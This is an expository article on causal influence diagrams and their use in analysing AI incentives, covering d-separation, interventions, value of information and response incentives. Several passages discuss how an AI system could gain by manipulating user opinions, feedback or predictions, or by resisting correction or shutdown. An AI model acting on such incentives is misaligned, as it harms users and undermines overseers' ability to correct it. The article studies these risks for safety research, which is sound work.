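# Analysing the safety and fairness of AI systems with causal influence diagrams

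## What a causal influence diagram shows

A causal influence diagram is a graph that shows what an agent decides, what it can observe beforehand, what its objective depends on, and how these affect one another. Researchers use such diagrams to study the safety and fairness of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, particularly those trained to maximise some measure of success. The diagrams help them work out which behaviour an objective encourages, given what the system can observe and affect. For example, a university that trains a program to predict students' grades may want to know whether rewarding accuracy creates an incentive to use an applicant's race. The operator of a recommendation system rewarded for clicks may want to know whether the system could get more clicks by changing users' opinions. Some of these questions can be answered from the graph's arrows alone, without measuring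 probabilities or inspecting the program's internals.

### Nodes, arrows and policies

*Causality: A Brief Introduction*, by Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, uses the example of Mr Jones, who wants green grass and checks for rain before deciding whether to turn on his sprinkler.

```
(Rain) - - - - - > [Sprinkler]
    \                   |
     \                  v
      `---------> <Green grass>
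```

Round brackets mark a chance node, a variable that the environment settles. Square brackets mark a decision node, which the agent settles. Angle brackets mark a utility node, a number that the agent tries to make as large as possible; where a diagram has several, the agent maximises their sum. (Published diagrams usually have rounded shapes, rectangles and diamonds instead.)

A solid arrow stands for direct causal influence, so a change in the first variable may change the second even if everything else stays fixed. The dashed arrow runs into a decision and means that Mr Jones knows whether it is raining when he chooses. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) calls such arrows information links. The arrows cannot form a loop, so an agent cannot observe the consequences of a decision before making it.

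The missing arrows in a causal influence diagram matter more than the ones drawn. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) points out that an arrow means only that a causal mechanism may exist, and that a causal diagram's assumptions lie in its missing arrows. For example, Mr Jones's diagram has no arrow from the sprinkler to the rain, which rules out any effect of watering on the weather. Adding an unnecessary arrow therefore limits what a modeller can prove, while leaving out a real influence can lead to a false conclusion.

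A policy is a rule that assigns a decision to each possible observation, possibly with some randomness. Suppose it rains on 30 per cent of days, the grass turns green if it rains or if the sprinkler runs, and green grass is worth 1 and brown grass 0. If Mr Jones never waters, his expected utility, the average over all possible outcomes, is 0.3. If he waters on dry days, it is 1. An optimal policy attains the highest possible expected utility. There is more than one here, because the sprinkler makes no difference on rainy days. The objective does not require behaviour that only some optimal policies share, so several definitions used in incentive analysis refer to every optimal policy.

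Real systems are seldom optimal. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) concede that perfect rationality is almost always an unrealistic assumption, but defend it as the limit that increasingly intelligent systems approach. A conclusion about optimal policies is therefore better evidence of the direction in which training pushes a system than of what a partly trained system will do.

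### Interventions and counterfactuals

To ask what a system would gain by influencing something, one needs a notion of influence that correlation does not supply. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, introduces it with a garden in which nobody is deciding anything. There is a sprinkler, on or off, and grass, healthy or not, with these joint probabilities:

| | Grass unhealthy | Grass healthy |
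|---|---|---|
| Sprinkler off | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Sprinkler on | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Someone who sees healthy grass should conclude that the sprinkler is on with probability 0.45/0.50, or 0.9, which is an association. An intervention, usually written do(·), sets a variable directly and overrides whatever normally determines it. If a gardener transplants healthy grass into the plot, the probability that the sprinkler is on stays at 0.5, because the grass does not affect the sprinkler. If the gardener turns the sprinkler on, the grass is healthy with probability 0.9. Calculating the effects of these two interventions requires knowing the direction of the arrow between sprinkler and grass, and the table fits either direction equally well.

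When the model contains an agent, the timing of an intervention also matters. Mr Jones can adapt his watering rule to a change in his lawn only if he learns of the change before he chooses the rule. Hammond and colleagues therefore distinguish interventions to which the agent can adapt its policy from those to which it cannot.

A counterfactual concerns what would have happened, given what did happen. For example, given that the grass in Carey's garden is healthy, how likely is it that the grass would be healthy if the sprinkler were on? To calculate this, we first use the observation to update beliefs about the background conditions, then force the sprinkler on, and finally work out the result under the updated conditions. This requires a structural causal model, in which the background conditions are separate variables and fixed functions of them determine everything else.

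Two such models fit the garden. In the first, 90 per cent of grass is healthy only with watering and 10 per cent only without it. In the second, 10 per cent is healthy regardless, 80 per cent needs water and 10 per cent is never healthy. (Carey's figure gives 5, 90 and 5 per cent for the second model, but 10, 80 and 10 reproduce the table.) Both models match the table and the results of every possible intervention on the sprinkler and the grass. Under the first model, grass observed to be healthy is the water-needing kind with probability 0.9, so that is also the probability that it would be healthy with the sprinkler on. Under the second, the observation rules out grass that is never healthy, and all the rest is healthy with water, so the probability is 1.

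These models disagree about the counterfactual, but no experiment on the sprinkler and the grass could tell them apart. Any claim that a particular applicant would have received a different decision had her race been different has the same problem. Carey acknowledges the criticism that questions combining contradictory settings of one variable rest on assumptions no experiment can test, and replies that in many cases one can still bound the answer.

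A structural causal influence model adds an agent to this machinery. In the definition of Everitt and colleagues it has four parts:

- a causal influence diagram;
- a background variable for each node, standing for whatever the diagram leaves out;
- a function for each node other than the decision, which fixes the node's value from its parents in the graph and its background variable;
- a probability distribution under which the background variables are independent.

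The decision has no function until the agent adopts a policy, which supplies one. The result is an ordinary structural causal model, in which interventions and counterfactuals have their usual meaning. The model also allows nested counterfactuals, which follow the effect of an intervention along only one causal path. For instance, one can ask how often a user would click on the usual posts if her opinions were those that a different selection of posts would have produced.

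### Reading independence from the arrows

Most proofs about incentives rest on d-separation, a test that shows when two variables must be independent once the values of certain others are known. The test follows paths through the graph, along or against the arrows, and checks whether information can pass each intermediate node, which falls into one of three cases.

In a chain, the arrows all point the same way. Everitt and colleagues borrow a graph from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, burglar → alarm → call, in which a burglar may set off an alarm and the alarm may prompt a call from the security company. Learning of a call makes a burglary more probable. But if we already know whether the alarm rang, the call tells us nothing more about a burglary, because knowing the middle node closes the path.

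In a fork, the middle node is a common cause of the other two. Another example is a program that uses a step counter to recommend a calorie intake that will improve a user's fitness. Physical activity raises both the step count and fitness (step count ← physical activity → fitness). Along this path, the step count gives information about fitness only while physical activity is unknown.

A collider, where two arrows meet, behaves the opposite way. An earthquake can also set off the alarm, so the alarm is a collider on the path burglar → alarm ← earthquake. Burglaries and earthquakes are independent, so the path starts out closed, but knowing whether the alarm rang opens it. Suppose each happens on one night in a hundred, either one always triggers the alarm, and nothing else does. If the alarm rings, the probability of a burglary rises to about one half. News of an earthquake then brings it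 back down to one in a hundred, because the earthquake already explains the alarm. Knowing about a descendant of the collider, such as the call, also opens the path.

A path is open only if information can pass through every intermediate node, so one blocked node closes it. Two sets of variables are d-separated if every path between them is closed, and they are then independent in every model with that graph. If any path is open, they are dependent in at least one such model, and in almost all of them according to a 1995 result by Christopher Meek that Carey cites.

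Suppose the calorie recommender also receives an estimate of walking distance, computed with some noise from the step count alone. Given the step count and the recommendation, the estimate carries no information about fitness, because every path between them is blocked. Any path that leaves the estimate through the step count is blocked there, since the step count is known and is not a collider on the path. The path from the estimate through the recommendation to fitness is blocked at the recommendation, which is a known link in a chain. The remaining path is estimate → recommendation ← step count ← physical activity → fitness. The recommendation is a collider on this path, so knowing its value lets information through, but the known step count then blocks it. The estimate is therefore d-separated from fitness, and the program can ignore it without performing any worse, whatever the probabilities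 are.

### Ruling out and admitting

A graphical criterion is a rule that decides from the graph alone whether a property is possible. It is sound if it never wrongly rules the property out, and complete if it rules the property out whenever no model with that graph has it. A proof of soundness must cover every model with the graph. Completeness is usually proved by constructing, for any graph where the criterion does not rule the property out, a model with that graph that has the property.

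Mr Jones's lawn shows why the second kind of verdict is weaker. Rain has its own arrow to the grass, so it stays d-connected to the grass even when the state of the sprinkler is known, and the criterion cannot rule out that checking the weather is useful. In the model given earlier, checking is useless because he can obtain the full utility of 1 by watering every day. Changing one function, so that rain and the sprinkler together drown the lawn, makes checking useful. He still obtains 1 if he checks, but if he doesn't, the best he can do is water every day and have green grass on the 70 per cent of days that are dry, for an expected utility of 0.7. Both models have the same graph, which admits the property, meaning that some model with this graph has it. Whether a given model has it depends on the functions and probabilities.

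Everitt and colleagues accept that graphs can overstate incentives for this reason, and suggest that Meek's result could probably be adapted to show that the exceptions are rare. That seems too hopeful for the usefulness of observations. If watering is clearly the better choice in both wet and dry weather, it remains better after small changes in the probabilities, so checking the weather is pointless across a whole range of models. A correct graph can therefore prove that an incentive is absent, but when it admits an incentive, the numbers still need to be examined.

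Completeness does not follow from d-separation alone. Everitt and colleagues explain that a variable may be statistically related to utility without raising the best expected utility an agent can attain, so they had to construct suitable models separately. Their criteria are complete for graphs with one decision. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends one of them to graphs with several decisions, provided the agent can choose well at each decision without knowing which rules it followed at earlier ones.

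### From decision analysis to AI safety

The oldest of these ideas is the value of information, which Ronald Howard defined in 1966 as the gain in the best attainable expected utility when a decision-maker observes a variable before choosing. Influence diagrams appeared in decision analysis in the following decade, and Howard and James Matheson published the standard account of them in 1984. *Influence Diagrams for Statistical Modelling* (Smith, 1989) made their results on conditional independence rigorous and generalised them. Ross Shachter, who also helped to develop the value of control (the gain from being able to set a variable), valued the diagrams for "explicitly revealing irrelevance and the flow of information". Analysts of that period cared about irrelevance mainly because it saved work, since ignoring an observation that cannot matter leaves fewer policies to search.

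Those diagrams were only partly causal. They showed what a decision affects, but arrows elsewhere could stand for mere correlation. In 2002 the statistician Philip Dawid described a version with a function at every node except the decisions, which became the structural causal influence model. He objected that such functions require a modeller to specify relationships she may know nothing about, and that her arbitrary choice can change the answer to a counterfactual, as it does in Carey's garden. Dawid (2014) still preferred an approach that needs only a small extension of ordinary statistics. Incentive analysis still uses these functions because some of its definitions are counterfactual and require them.

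Decision analysts had used the diagrams to make better choices. From 2019, Everitt and his co-authors used them to predict what a machine learning system would do if training made it good at its objective. Other researchers have also adopted them. For example, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses them to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

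Van Merwijk and colleagues name four areas in which causal influence diagrams have been useful. In fairness research, the diagrams show whether an optimal predictor could have reason to let a sensitive attribute such as race affect its decisions. For redirectability, they show whether a system could gain by resisting or steering new instructions, correction or shutdown. Work on ambition uses them to examine whether influence or resources beyond the assigned task would help an agent earn its reward. For systems that learn their reward from people, they show whether the system could do better by manipulating the feedback than by doing what the people want.

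## Drawing the diagram of an AI system

A proof about a diagram applies to a real system only if the diagram describes that system correctly. The recommendation system rewarded for clicks, an example from Everitt and colleagues, shows what drawing a diagram involves. Its designers want it to recommend posts that suit the user's interests, but not to polarise her opinions so that her clicks become more predictable.

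### The steps in order

The first step is to specify the agent and the moment of decision. Here the agent is the recommender, and the decision is its choice of posts for one visit. The moment determines what the agent could know when choosing, which could include the user's opinions before the visit but not after it. Everitt and colleagues also consider a single decision adequate for modelling supervised learning and the choice of a whole policy in a task with many steps.

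The next step is to list the observations. A variable gets an information link only if the system receives it as input before choosing. The recommender receives a model of opinions, not the opinions themselves, so the link runs from the model. The list also depends on what the system already knows about its environment. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) draws an agent in a Markov decision process, an environment whose next state depends only on the current state and action. An agent that knows how states and rewards arise needs an information link only from the current state. Otherwise, it also needs links from past states and rewards, because they carry information about the environment.

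The third step is to write down the objective that training optimises, which may differ from the one in the design document. If the system is trained on clicks, the utility node represents clicks, even if the company wants satisfied users. After training, a system often runs with fixed parameters and receives no reward. The 2019 paper therefore calls the agent's utility "a kind of fiction", but a useful one, since the system still acts as if it were optimising its training reward.

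The next step is to add the variables that raise concern, in this case the user's opinions after she has seen the posts. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives some rules for choosing variables. One must know how to measure and set each variable. Its possible values must cover every case without overlapping, and no value of one variable may exclude a value of another by definition. "Number of posts" and "number of political posts" break the last rule, because five posts cannot include six political ones.

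The diagram must also include any common cause of variables already in it, because the background variables of a structural causal influence model are independent of one another. When a system learns its reward from human feedback, a modeller can leave out the learned reward model for simplicity, but must include the person's preferences because they are the reason separate pieces of feedback agree. A single node for the state of the world is easier to read than several, but if the agent could alter the computer that calculates its reward, the state of that computer needs its own node.

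The fifth step is to draw the causal arrows. The 2019 paper gives a test for this: there should be a directed path from one variable to another if, and only if, an outside intervention on the first could affect the second. For the recommender, the result is this diagram:

```
(Original opinions) ----> (Model of opinions) - - > [Posts to show]
         |                                            |       |
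         v                                            |       v
(Influenced opinions) <-------------------------------'    <Clicks>
         |                                                    ^
         `----------------------------------------------------'
```

The last step is to justify each missing arrow, since every proof relies on those absences. Omitting the arrow from the original opinions to clicks assumes that old opinions affect clicking only through the opinions the user holds when she clicks. Omitting the arrow from the model of her opinions to her influenced opinions assumes that the model affects them only through the posts. This second assumption would fail if the site also used the model to choose advertisements that changed her views. A good justification cites the order of events, how engineers built the system, or an experiment. A lack of observed correlation is a weaker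 justification, because two causal influences can cancel out.

In the finished diagram, a path runs from the posts through the influenced opinions to clicks. The diagram therefore admits an instrumental control incentive on those opinions, meaning the decision's effect on them may change the expected utility under every optimal policy.

### Why the arrows must be causal

Carey shows with a small example that a diagram can fit all the data and still lead to the wrong conclusion. An agent chooses D, which is 0 or 1. A second variable, W, copies D, and the utility is U = W + D. Since W always equals D, someone could also write U = 2D and leave out the arrow from W to U.

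```
True structure:   [D] ----> (W) ----> <U>        U = W + D
                   |                   ^
                   `-------------------'

Second drawing:   [D] ----> (W)                  U = 2D
                   |
                   `----------------> <U>
```

Both drawings give a utility of 2 when D is 1 and 0 when D is 0, whatever policy the agent follows. They differ only if somebody interferes with W. With D at 1 and W forced to 0, the real utility is 1, but the second drawing implies 2. Half of the agent's utility really does come through W, so W has an instrumental control incentive, and the second drawing wrongly rules it out. (Carey also credits W with positive value of control. This requires W to have a possible value above 1, because otherwise the agent already obtains the maximum by choosing D = 1.)

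Reversing an arrow can cause similar problems. In Carey's second pair of drawings, a random bit Y determines W, and the utility is again W + D. If Y is a fair coin, the best expected utility is 1.5, and an agent able to set Y could raise it to 2. In the other drawing, W is the random bit and Y copies it. This drawing fits the same data, but setting Y would not change the utility. Older influence diagrams, which are only partly causal, allow either drawing in each pair. They are adequate for choosing D, but not for working out what an agent gains by influencing or controlling something else. As with the sprinkler and the grass, records of what happened are not enough to determine the arrows.

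### Where the agent ends

Sometimes every arrow is defensible and the verdict still depends on what the modeller treats as the agent. Carey illustrates this with an example from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Q-learning is a method in which a system learns to estimate the reward that each action will bring in each state, and then picks the action with the highest estimate. For a task with one action, there are two natural drawings:

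```
A. The whole learner is the agent

   .------------------------------.
   |                              v
(State) - - > [Action] ----> (Next state) ----> <Reward>

B. The inner maximiser is the agent

   .------------------------------.
   |                              v
(State) - - > [Action] ----> (Next state) ----> (Reward)
   |             |
   |             v
   `----> <Estimated reward>
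```

In drawing A, the action affects the reward through the next state, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on the next state. In drawing B, the agent is only the part that looks up the estimates and picks the largest. Once training has fixed the estimates, they depend only on the state and the action. The next state is not on any path to the utility node, so any effect on it counts as a side effect.

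Drawings A and B describe the same system with the same behaviour. Carey notes that under drawing B, a harmful influence on the next state may still be finely tuned to the objective. Drawing A better predicts what such a system will do, because training fitted the estimates to the rewards that followed from those next states. An engineer who trusted drawing B would conclude that the system has no incentive to influence its surroundings, although it picks actions according to how much reward their consequences brought in training.

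Kenton and colleagues analyse a closely related system, in which an "actor" chooses actions on the advice of a "critic" that learns to predict reward. They draw two agents with separate utilities. The actor's utility favours the action the critic rates highest, and the critic's utility favours ratings that match the actual rewards. If the actor is not drawn as an agent, the diagram shows no instrumental control incentive on the state or the reward, a result they reject as incorrect. Their two-agent drawing is accurate, but single-agent incentive concepts do not apply to it. Merging the actor and critic into one agent, as in drawing A, is also accurate and gives the expected answer.

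### Finding the decisions by experiment

Kenton and colleagues use a test to identify agents instead of relying on the modeller's judgement. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. To apply this definition, they add a mechanism node for every variable, which represents the rule that determines the variable from its parents. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule.

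The example is a mouse in the middle square of three. It chooses to go left or right, but ice makes it slip the opposite way 25 per cent of the time. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square otherwise. Going right therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.7, compared with 0.3 for going left. If the experimenter puts the cheese on the left 90 per cent of the time, or changes the ice so that the mouse slips 75 per cent of the time, left becomes the better choice, and a mouse that has had time to learn about the change will switch to it.

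The experimenter tests whether one mechanism affects another by changing the first, holding everything else fixed, and seeing whether the second responds. The agent must be able to learn of the change, so the experimenter keeps the change in place over many trials and measures the agent's behaviour once it has settled. In this case, the mouse's decision rule responds to both the ice and where the cheese is placed.

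Further tests separate goals from means. If the mouse's position no longer affects its chance of getting cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so its position was only a means. If nothing further depends on the cheese, the mouse still adapts to changes in how its position leads to cheese, which shows that getting cheese is the utility. If the mouse's choice no longer affects where it goes, it stops adapting altogether, which shows that the choice is a decision.

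Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the correct diagram under certain assumptions. For example, agents must choose optimally after every change, and the experimenter must be able to impose any deterministic rule on any variable. Few real systems allow such interventions, though simulations and thought experiments may. The procedure also fails in some important cases. If a robot and a human share the same utility, it labels them as one agent. If each of two agents can affect only the other's utility, it can miss a decision-maker.

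The test also helps with the Q-learner, because it shows that an agent can include the process that creates a system. If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat won't adapt, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known. Likewise, a trained policy with fixed parameters usually fails the test, while the training process that produced it passes.

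Whether a variable is labelled a decision or a utility still depends on which other variables the modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues consider a thermometer, its blueprint and whether its readings are correct. When the diagram includes all three, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is the utility. Leaving out the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, while leaving out correctness makes it the utility. Each labelling is reasonable for its own diagram, so the method cannot determine which variables a modeller should start with.

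#### When the objective is itself learned

Mechanisms also reveal an ambiguity that an ordinary diagram hides. To stop a recommender from manipulating opinions, Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding it for the clicks predicted from a model of the user's original opinions. In their diagram, the user's influenced opinions no longer lie on a path to the utility node, so the incentive disappears. Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on where the predictions come from. If engineers fitted them to past clicks, they already reflect how people's opinions shifted in response to recommended posts. If users had reacted differently, the predictions would be different, and so would the policy. The system could therefore be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way even though the diagram shows no incentive to do so.

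The original proposal was probably based on a different way of predicting clicks, but the diagram does not distinguish the two. Kenton and colleagues conclude that one can trust a graphical analysis only when no mechanism other than the agent's decision rules responds to another mechanism. This condition is hard to meet in machine learning, because engineers often fit the objective to data. Drawing B of the Q-learner also violates it, since the estimated rewards come from training and would change if the environment changed.

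### Drawings of training schemes

The 2019 paper by Everitt, Kumar and colleagues draws a range of proposals for safe AI in a common notation, so that a reader can compare them arrow by arrow. In reward modelling, an agent learns a reward function from human feedback while it acts. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a human and an agent act together for the same reward, but only the human knows what the reward is, and the agent must infer it from what she does. Leaving out the states of the world, the main difference looks like this:

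```
Reward modelling

(Preferences) ----> (Feedback) ----> <Reward>

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

(Preferences) ---------------------> <Reward>
      :
      ` - - > [Human's action] - - > [Agent's action]
```

In the first scheme, preferences affect the reward only through the feedback, which also depends on the agent's past actions. In the second, preferences determine the reward directly, and the human's action is evidence about them. Both schemes are described as learning what people want, but only the first makes the agent's reward depend on data that the agent can affect.

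The diagram of a question-answering system depends on whether its answers can affect the world. In ordinary supervised learning, the reward depends on the answer and on the true state of the world, and the answer has no effect on that state. A program that predicts share prices may break this assumption if traders act on its predictions before anyone scores them. The diagram then needs an arrow from the answer to the state, and the program can earn reward through a self-fulfilling prophecy. For example, if it predicts that a share will be worthless in a week and enough people trust it, the prediction could bankrupt the company and so come true.

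*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) reports that indifference methods, which aim to make an agent indifferent to interventions such as shutdown, were much harder to draw than expected. Earlier diagrams showed these methods in action, but did not show their use in the underlying graph structure. The paper suggests using two diagrams for some designs to make the role of the agent's machine learning system more explicit.

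Drawing a policy as an ordinary decision causes a different problem. Kenton and colleagues discuss an earlier diagram of an agent whose actions a human can override. The diagram has an information link from the overriding rule to the agent's policy, because the agent may learn the rule during training. A reader could easily think the agent sees, before each action, whether a human will override it. Kenton and colleagues instead put the decision rule among the mechanisms and use information links only for what the agent observes when it acts.

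### Software and larger systems

Once a diagram exists, a computer can do much of the checking. In *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues describe PyCID, a Python library for diagrams with one or several agents. It tests d-separation and applies the graphical criteria for incentives. If the modeller also supplies functions and probabilities, it can compute optimal policies and the effects of interventions. PyCID cannot check whether the arrows match the real system, but the modeller can add an arrow she is unsure of and run the criteria again. If a result changes, it depended on leaving that arrow out, so she needs evidence about whether the arrow belongs in the diagram.

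Large systems are easier to draw in parts. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) extends the structural causal influence model to allow this. Its models can limit which decisions are available, as a budget does, and can leave some starting variables open, with neither a function nor a probability distribution. Two models join where a variable in one takes the place of an open variable in the other, and the shared variables form a bridge between them.

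A consumer who lives for two periods can save in the first, and her savings, with interest, add to her resources in the second. Those savings are the bridge between the periods. An analyst can find the best second-period policy for each amount of savings, then use the results to choose first-period spending. This works if the later decisions and the observations they are based on d-separate the bridge from the later utilities. It can also greatly reduce computation. With a thousand candidate policies for each period and ten possible amounts of savings, the search shrinks from a million combinations to about eleven thousand.

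The bridge must include everything from the first part that affects the second. If heavy spending in the first period makes the same spending less satisfying later, the bridge must include first-period spending as well as savings. Similarly, a diagram of a recommender drawn one visit at a time would be incomplete if the modeller carried over the record of clicks but left out changes in the user's opinions.

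A structural causal decision process repeats such a model over time and adds a variable for how heavily the agent discounts the future. It can also model how the agent forms memories, instead of assuming that the agent updates its beliefs rationally. So far the framework covers only a single agent, and its composition results apply to finding optimal policies, not to incentives. Benthall and Lujan are implementing the framework in the software project scikit-agent.

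### Drawing errors and how they show

Most drawing errors leave signs that a modeller can look for in the system itself, in a simulation or in a thought experiment.

| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| A causal arrow is missing | Setting one variable by hand changes another, although the diagram has no directed path between them |
| A common cause is missing | Two variables stay correlated when the diagram implies that they should be independent |
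| An information link starts from something the system never receives | Changing that variable while keeping the system's inputs fixed never changes its decision |
| The utility node shows the intended goal instead of the trained one | When the two conflict, the trained system sacrifices the goal in the diagram |
| A means appears as a utility node | The agent loses interest in it once it no longer leads to anything else |
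| The agent is only a component of the system that pursues the goal | Retraining in a changed environment alters the decisions, although the changed part has no path to the utility node |
| A learned objective appears as a fixed one | Fitting it to data from people who react differently produces a different objective |
| The policy appears as an ordinary decision | An information link stands for something the agent learns only over many trials |
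| Two variables overlap by definition | Nobody could set one of them freely while holding the other fixed |
| The bridge between two parts is too narrow | An earlier choice changes what is best later, even when every bridge variable has the same value |

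## Finding which facts an optimal decision depends on

A system often receives more facts than it needs. The arrows into the decision in the diagram show which of those facts an optimal agent might use and which it can ignore without loss. The same analysis covers facts that the system learns about only indirectly, through something else it observes.

### The value of seeing a coin

Suppose an agent calls heads or tails on a fair coin, earning 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The call has no influence on the coin. If the agent can't see the coin, every policy has an expected utility of 0.5. If it can, it calls whatever it sees and earns 1. The difference, 0.5, is the coin's value of information.

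For any variable X and decision D, the definition is

```
value of information of X  =  V*(with X → D)  -  V*(without X → D)
```

where V* is the highest expected utility that any policy attains in the model. The two models differ only in that arrow. The agent chooses its policy afresh in each, so the formula compares the best it can do with the fact to the best it can do without it.

An observation the agent already has is material if its value of information is positive, meaning that removing the arrow from it to the decision lowers the best attainable expected utility. For a variable the agent doesn't observe, the modeller first adds this arrow and then makes the same comparison. The variable can't be downstream of the decision, because the new arrow would then create a cycle.

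A lone agent can always ignore what it sees, so the value of information is never negative, but its size depends on the payoffs. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) removes that dependence by taking the largest factor by which a piece of information could multiply the agent's expected payoff, over all non-negative payoffs. In the paper's example, a buyer is offered a used car that is equally likely to be good or bad, and the factor is 2. The coin has the same structure, so seeing it can at most double the agent's expected payoff, whatever non-negative payoffs replace 1 and 0.

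### Pruning the observations

The agent could also have a sensor that reports the coin correctly with probability 0.8. If it had only the sensor, it would follow the reading and earn 0.8 on average, so the sensor would be worth 0.3. But the sensor is worth nothing to an agent that can already see the coin.

```
(Sensor) - - - - .
   ^             :
   |             v
(Coin) - - - > [Call] ----> <Win>
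   |                          ^
   `--------------------------'
```

The graph alone proves this. The procedure for a diagram with one decision is:

1. List the utility nodes downstream of the decision.
2. For each observation, check whether it is d-separated from all of those utilities, given the decision and every other observation. If it is, the observation is non-requisite.
3. Remove the information links from all the non-requisite observations. The diagram that remains is the minimal reduction.

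In the coin diagram, the only utility is the win. The path sensor ← coin → win is blocked because the agent knows the coin, and sensor → call → win is blocked because the call is given. On the path sensor → call ← coin → win, the call is a collider, so conditioning on it opens the path there, but the known coin still blocks it. The sensor is therefore non-requisite, and its arrow to the call can be removed. The coin's arrow to the call stays because the coin also has a direct arrow to the win, which nothing can block. Pruning cuts the number of deterministic policies to search from 16 to 4.

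The first step matters because information about utilities an agent can't affect doesn't help it make a better decision. If no utility lies downstream of the decision, every observation is non-requisite.

To test a variable that the system doesn't observe, the modeller adds an arrow from it to the decision and runs the procedure on the new diagram. For example, the click-driven recommender observes only a model of the user's original opinions. If the modeller adds an arrow from her actual original opinions, they are requisite, because they affect her later opinions and so her clicks. The model of her opinions then becomes non-requisite, because it was useful only as a stand-in for the opinions themselves.

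### Why a surviving arrow may still be useless

An observation that remains after pruning is material in at least one model with that graph, but it may not be material in the model being analysed. Suppose the coin is hidden and the agent has two sensors that err independently, one right with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.7. Each sensor remains connected to the win through the hidden coin, so both are requisite.

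When the two sensors agree, they are right with probability 0.56/0.62, or about 0.90. When they disagree, the better sensor is right with probability 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63. In both cases the agent should call what the better sensor shows, so it earns 0.8 with or without the weaker one. The weaker sensor changes how confident the agent should be but not what it should call, so its value of information is zero. Everitt and colleagues found that Nielsen and Jensen had overlooked such cases in a 1999 attempt at a completeness proof.

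An engineer who computes the value of each input separately can't safely delete every input whose value is zero. If both sensors were perfect, for example, neither would be material, since the agent could lose either one and still get an expected utility of 1, but losing both would cut that to 0.5. Graphical pruning avoids this problem. If each of several observations is d-separated from the utilities given all the others, then the whole group is d-separated from them given what remains, so the engineer can safely remove all their arrows at once.

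### Facts that reach the decision indirectly

Materiality concerns what an agent observes, but its decisions also depend on what causes those observations. Suppose a magnet with a random setting determines how the coin lands, and the agent sees the coin but not the magnet. Learning the setting would not help the agent, because it already sees how the coin landed. But if somebody changed the setting, the coin would land differently and the agent would change its call.

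Everitt and colleagues call this kind of dependence a response incentive. A policy responds to X if, under some background conditions, setting X to some value would change the decision. X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. The magnet therefore has a response incentive but no value of information. A hidden coin with no sensor has value of information, since seeing it would be worth 0.5, but it has no response incentive because nothing carries its state to the agent.

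A diagram with one decision admits a response incentive on X if and only if its minimal reduction has a directed path from X to the decision. In the example of the program that recommends a calorie intake, physical activity affects the step count, which the program needs. The path activity → step count → recommendation therefore remains in the minimal reduction, and the diagram admits a response incentive on activity. The estimate of walking distance leads to the recommendation only through an arrow that pruning removes, so the diagram does not admit a response incentive on the estimate.

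Unlike the test for value of information, this criterion requires the arrows to be causal. A modeller who drew the arrow from the coin to the magnet would wrongly conclude that no optimal agent needs to respond to the magnet.

In the model with two perfect sensors, neither sensor has a response incentive, because one optimal policy copies the left sensor and another copies the right. The hidden coin does have one, because every optimal policy must call the side that is up, and turning the coin over changes both readings. An auditor who checked only the inputs, one by one, would miss the coin's incentive.

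A response incentive is a warning sign on a sensitive attribute such as race, but desirable on an instruction to shut down. The absence of a response incentive shows only that some optimal policy ignores the variable, and training could settle on another optimal policy that uses it. For example, a system that has to call a coin it can see doesn't need a sensor that copies the coin perfectly, but calling what the sensor shows is also optimal. A designer who needs the system to ignore an input should remove that input.

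### How the proof works

The soundness half starts with any optimal policy and changes it so that it ignores the non-requisite observations. For each combination of requisite values, choose one combination of non-requisite values that can occur alongside it. Whenever those requisite values come up, the new policy does what the old one did in the chosen case. Given the requisite observations, the others carry no information about any utility the decision can affect, so a decision that is best in the chosen case is best in all of them. The new policy is therefore optimal as well. (Everitt and colleagues choose a single combination for all cases. This fails if some requisite values rule that combination out, but choosing case by case repairs the proof.)

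If the minimal reduction has no directed path from X to the decision, setting X cannot change any requisite observation, so the new policy makes the same decision as before. Since one optimal policy doesn't respond to X, there is no response incentive, whatever the functions and probabilities are.

To prove completeness, suppose the minimal reduction has a path from X to the decision D that enters through a requisite observation W. The proof requires a model in which every optimal policy responds to X. In a simple case, W and the utility share a hidden cause S, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The utility is S × D, so the agent gets a utility of 1 by matching S. X normally equals 1, and W equals X × S, so an optimal agent copies W and gets a utility of 1.

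Setting X to 0 makes W equal to 0, which leaves the agent with no information about S. The agent then earns 0 on average when its decision is scored against the original S, whereas it earned 1 before the intervention. The intervention must therefore have changed the decision under some background conditions. This holds for every optimal policy, so X has a response incentive.

When the open path from W to the utility runs through a collider, the construction works like a cipher. Suppose S and T are independent hidden variables, each 1 or −1 with equal probability. W equals S, another observation equals S × T, and the agent gains utility by matching T. Neither observation alone gives any information about T, but their product is T. Without W, the agent can only guess. Longer paths use more links of the same kind. The construction also proves that the criterion for value of information is complete,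 because X can be the observation W itself.

### Several decisions

Many systems make a sequence of decisions and may not remember everything they observed or decided earlier. In the diagrams of van Merwijk and colleagues, a later decision can depend directly on an earlier observation or decision only if an information link connects the two. Older work often assumed that an agent never forgets.

In one example, a spotter sees how a fair coin lands and either raises a flag or doesn't. A caller sees only the flag and calls heads or tails. They share the winnings, so a modeller can treat them as one agent that forgets how the coin landed between its two decisions.

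```
(Coin) - - > [Flag] - - > [Call] ----> <Win>
   |                                     ^
   `-------------------------------------'
```

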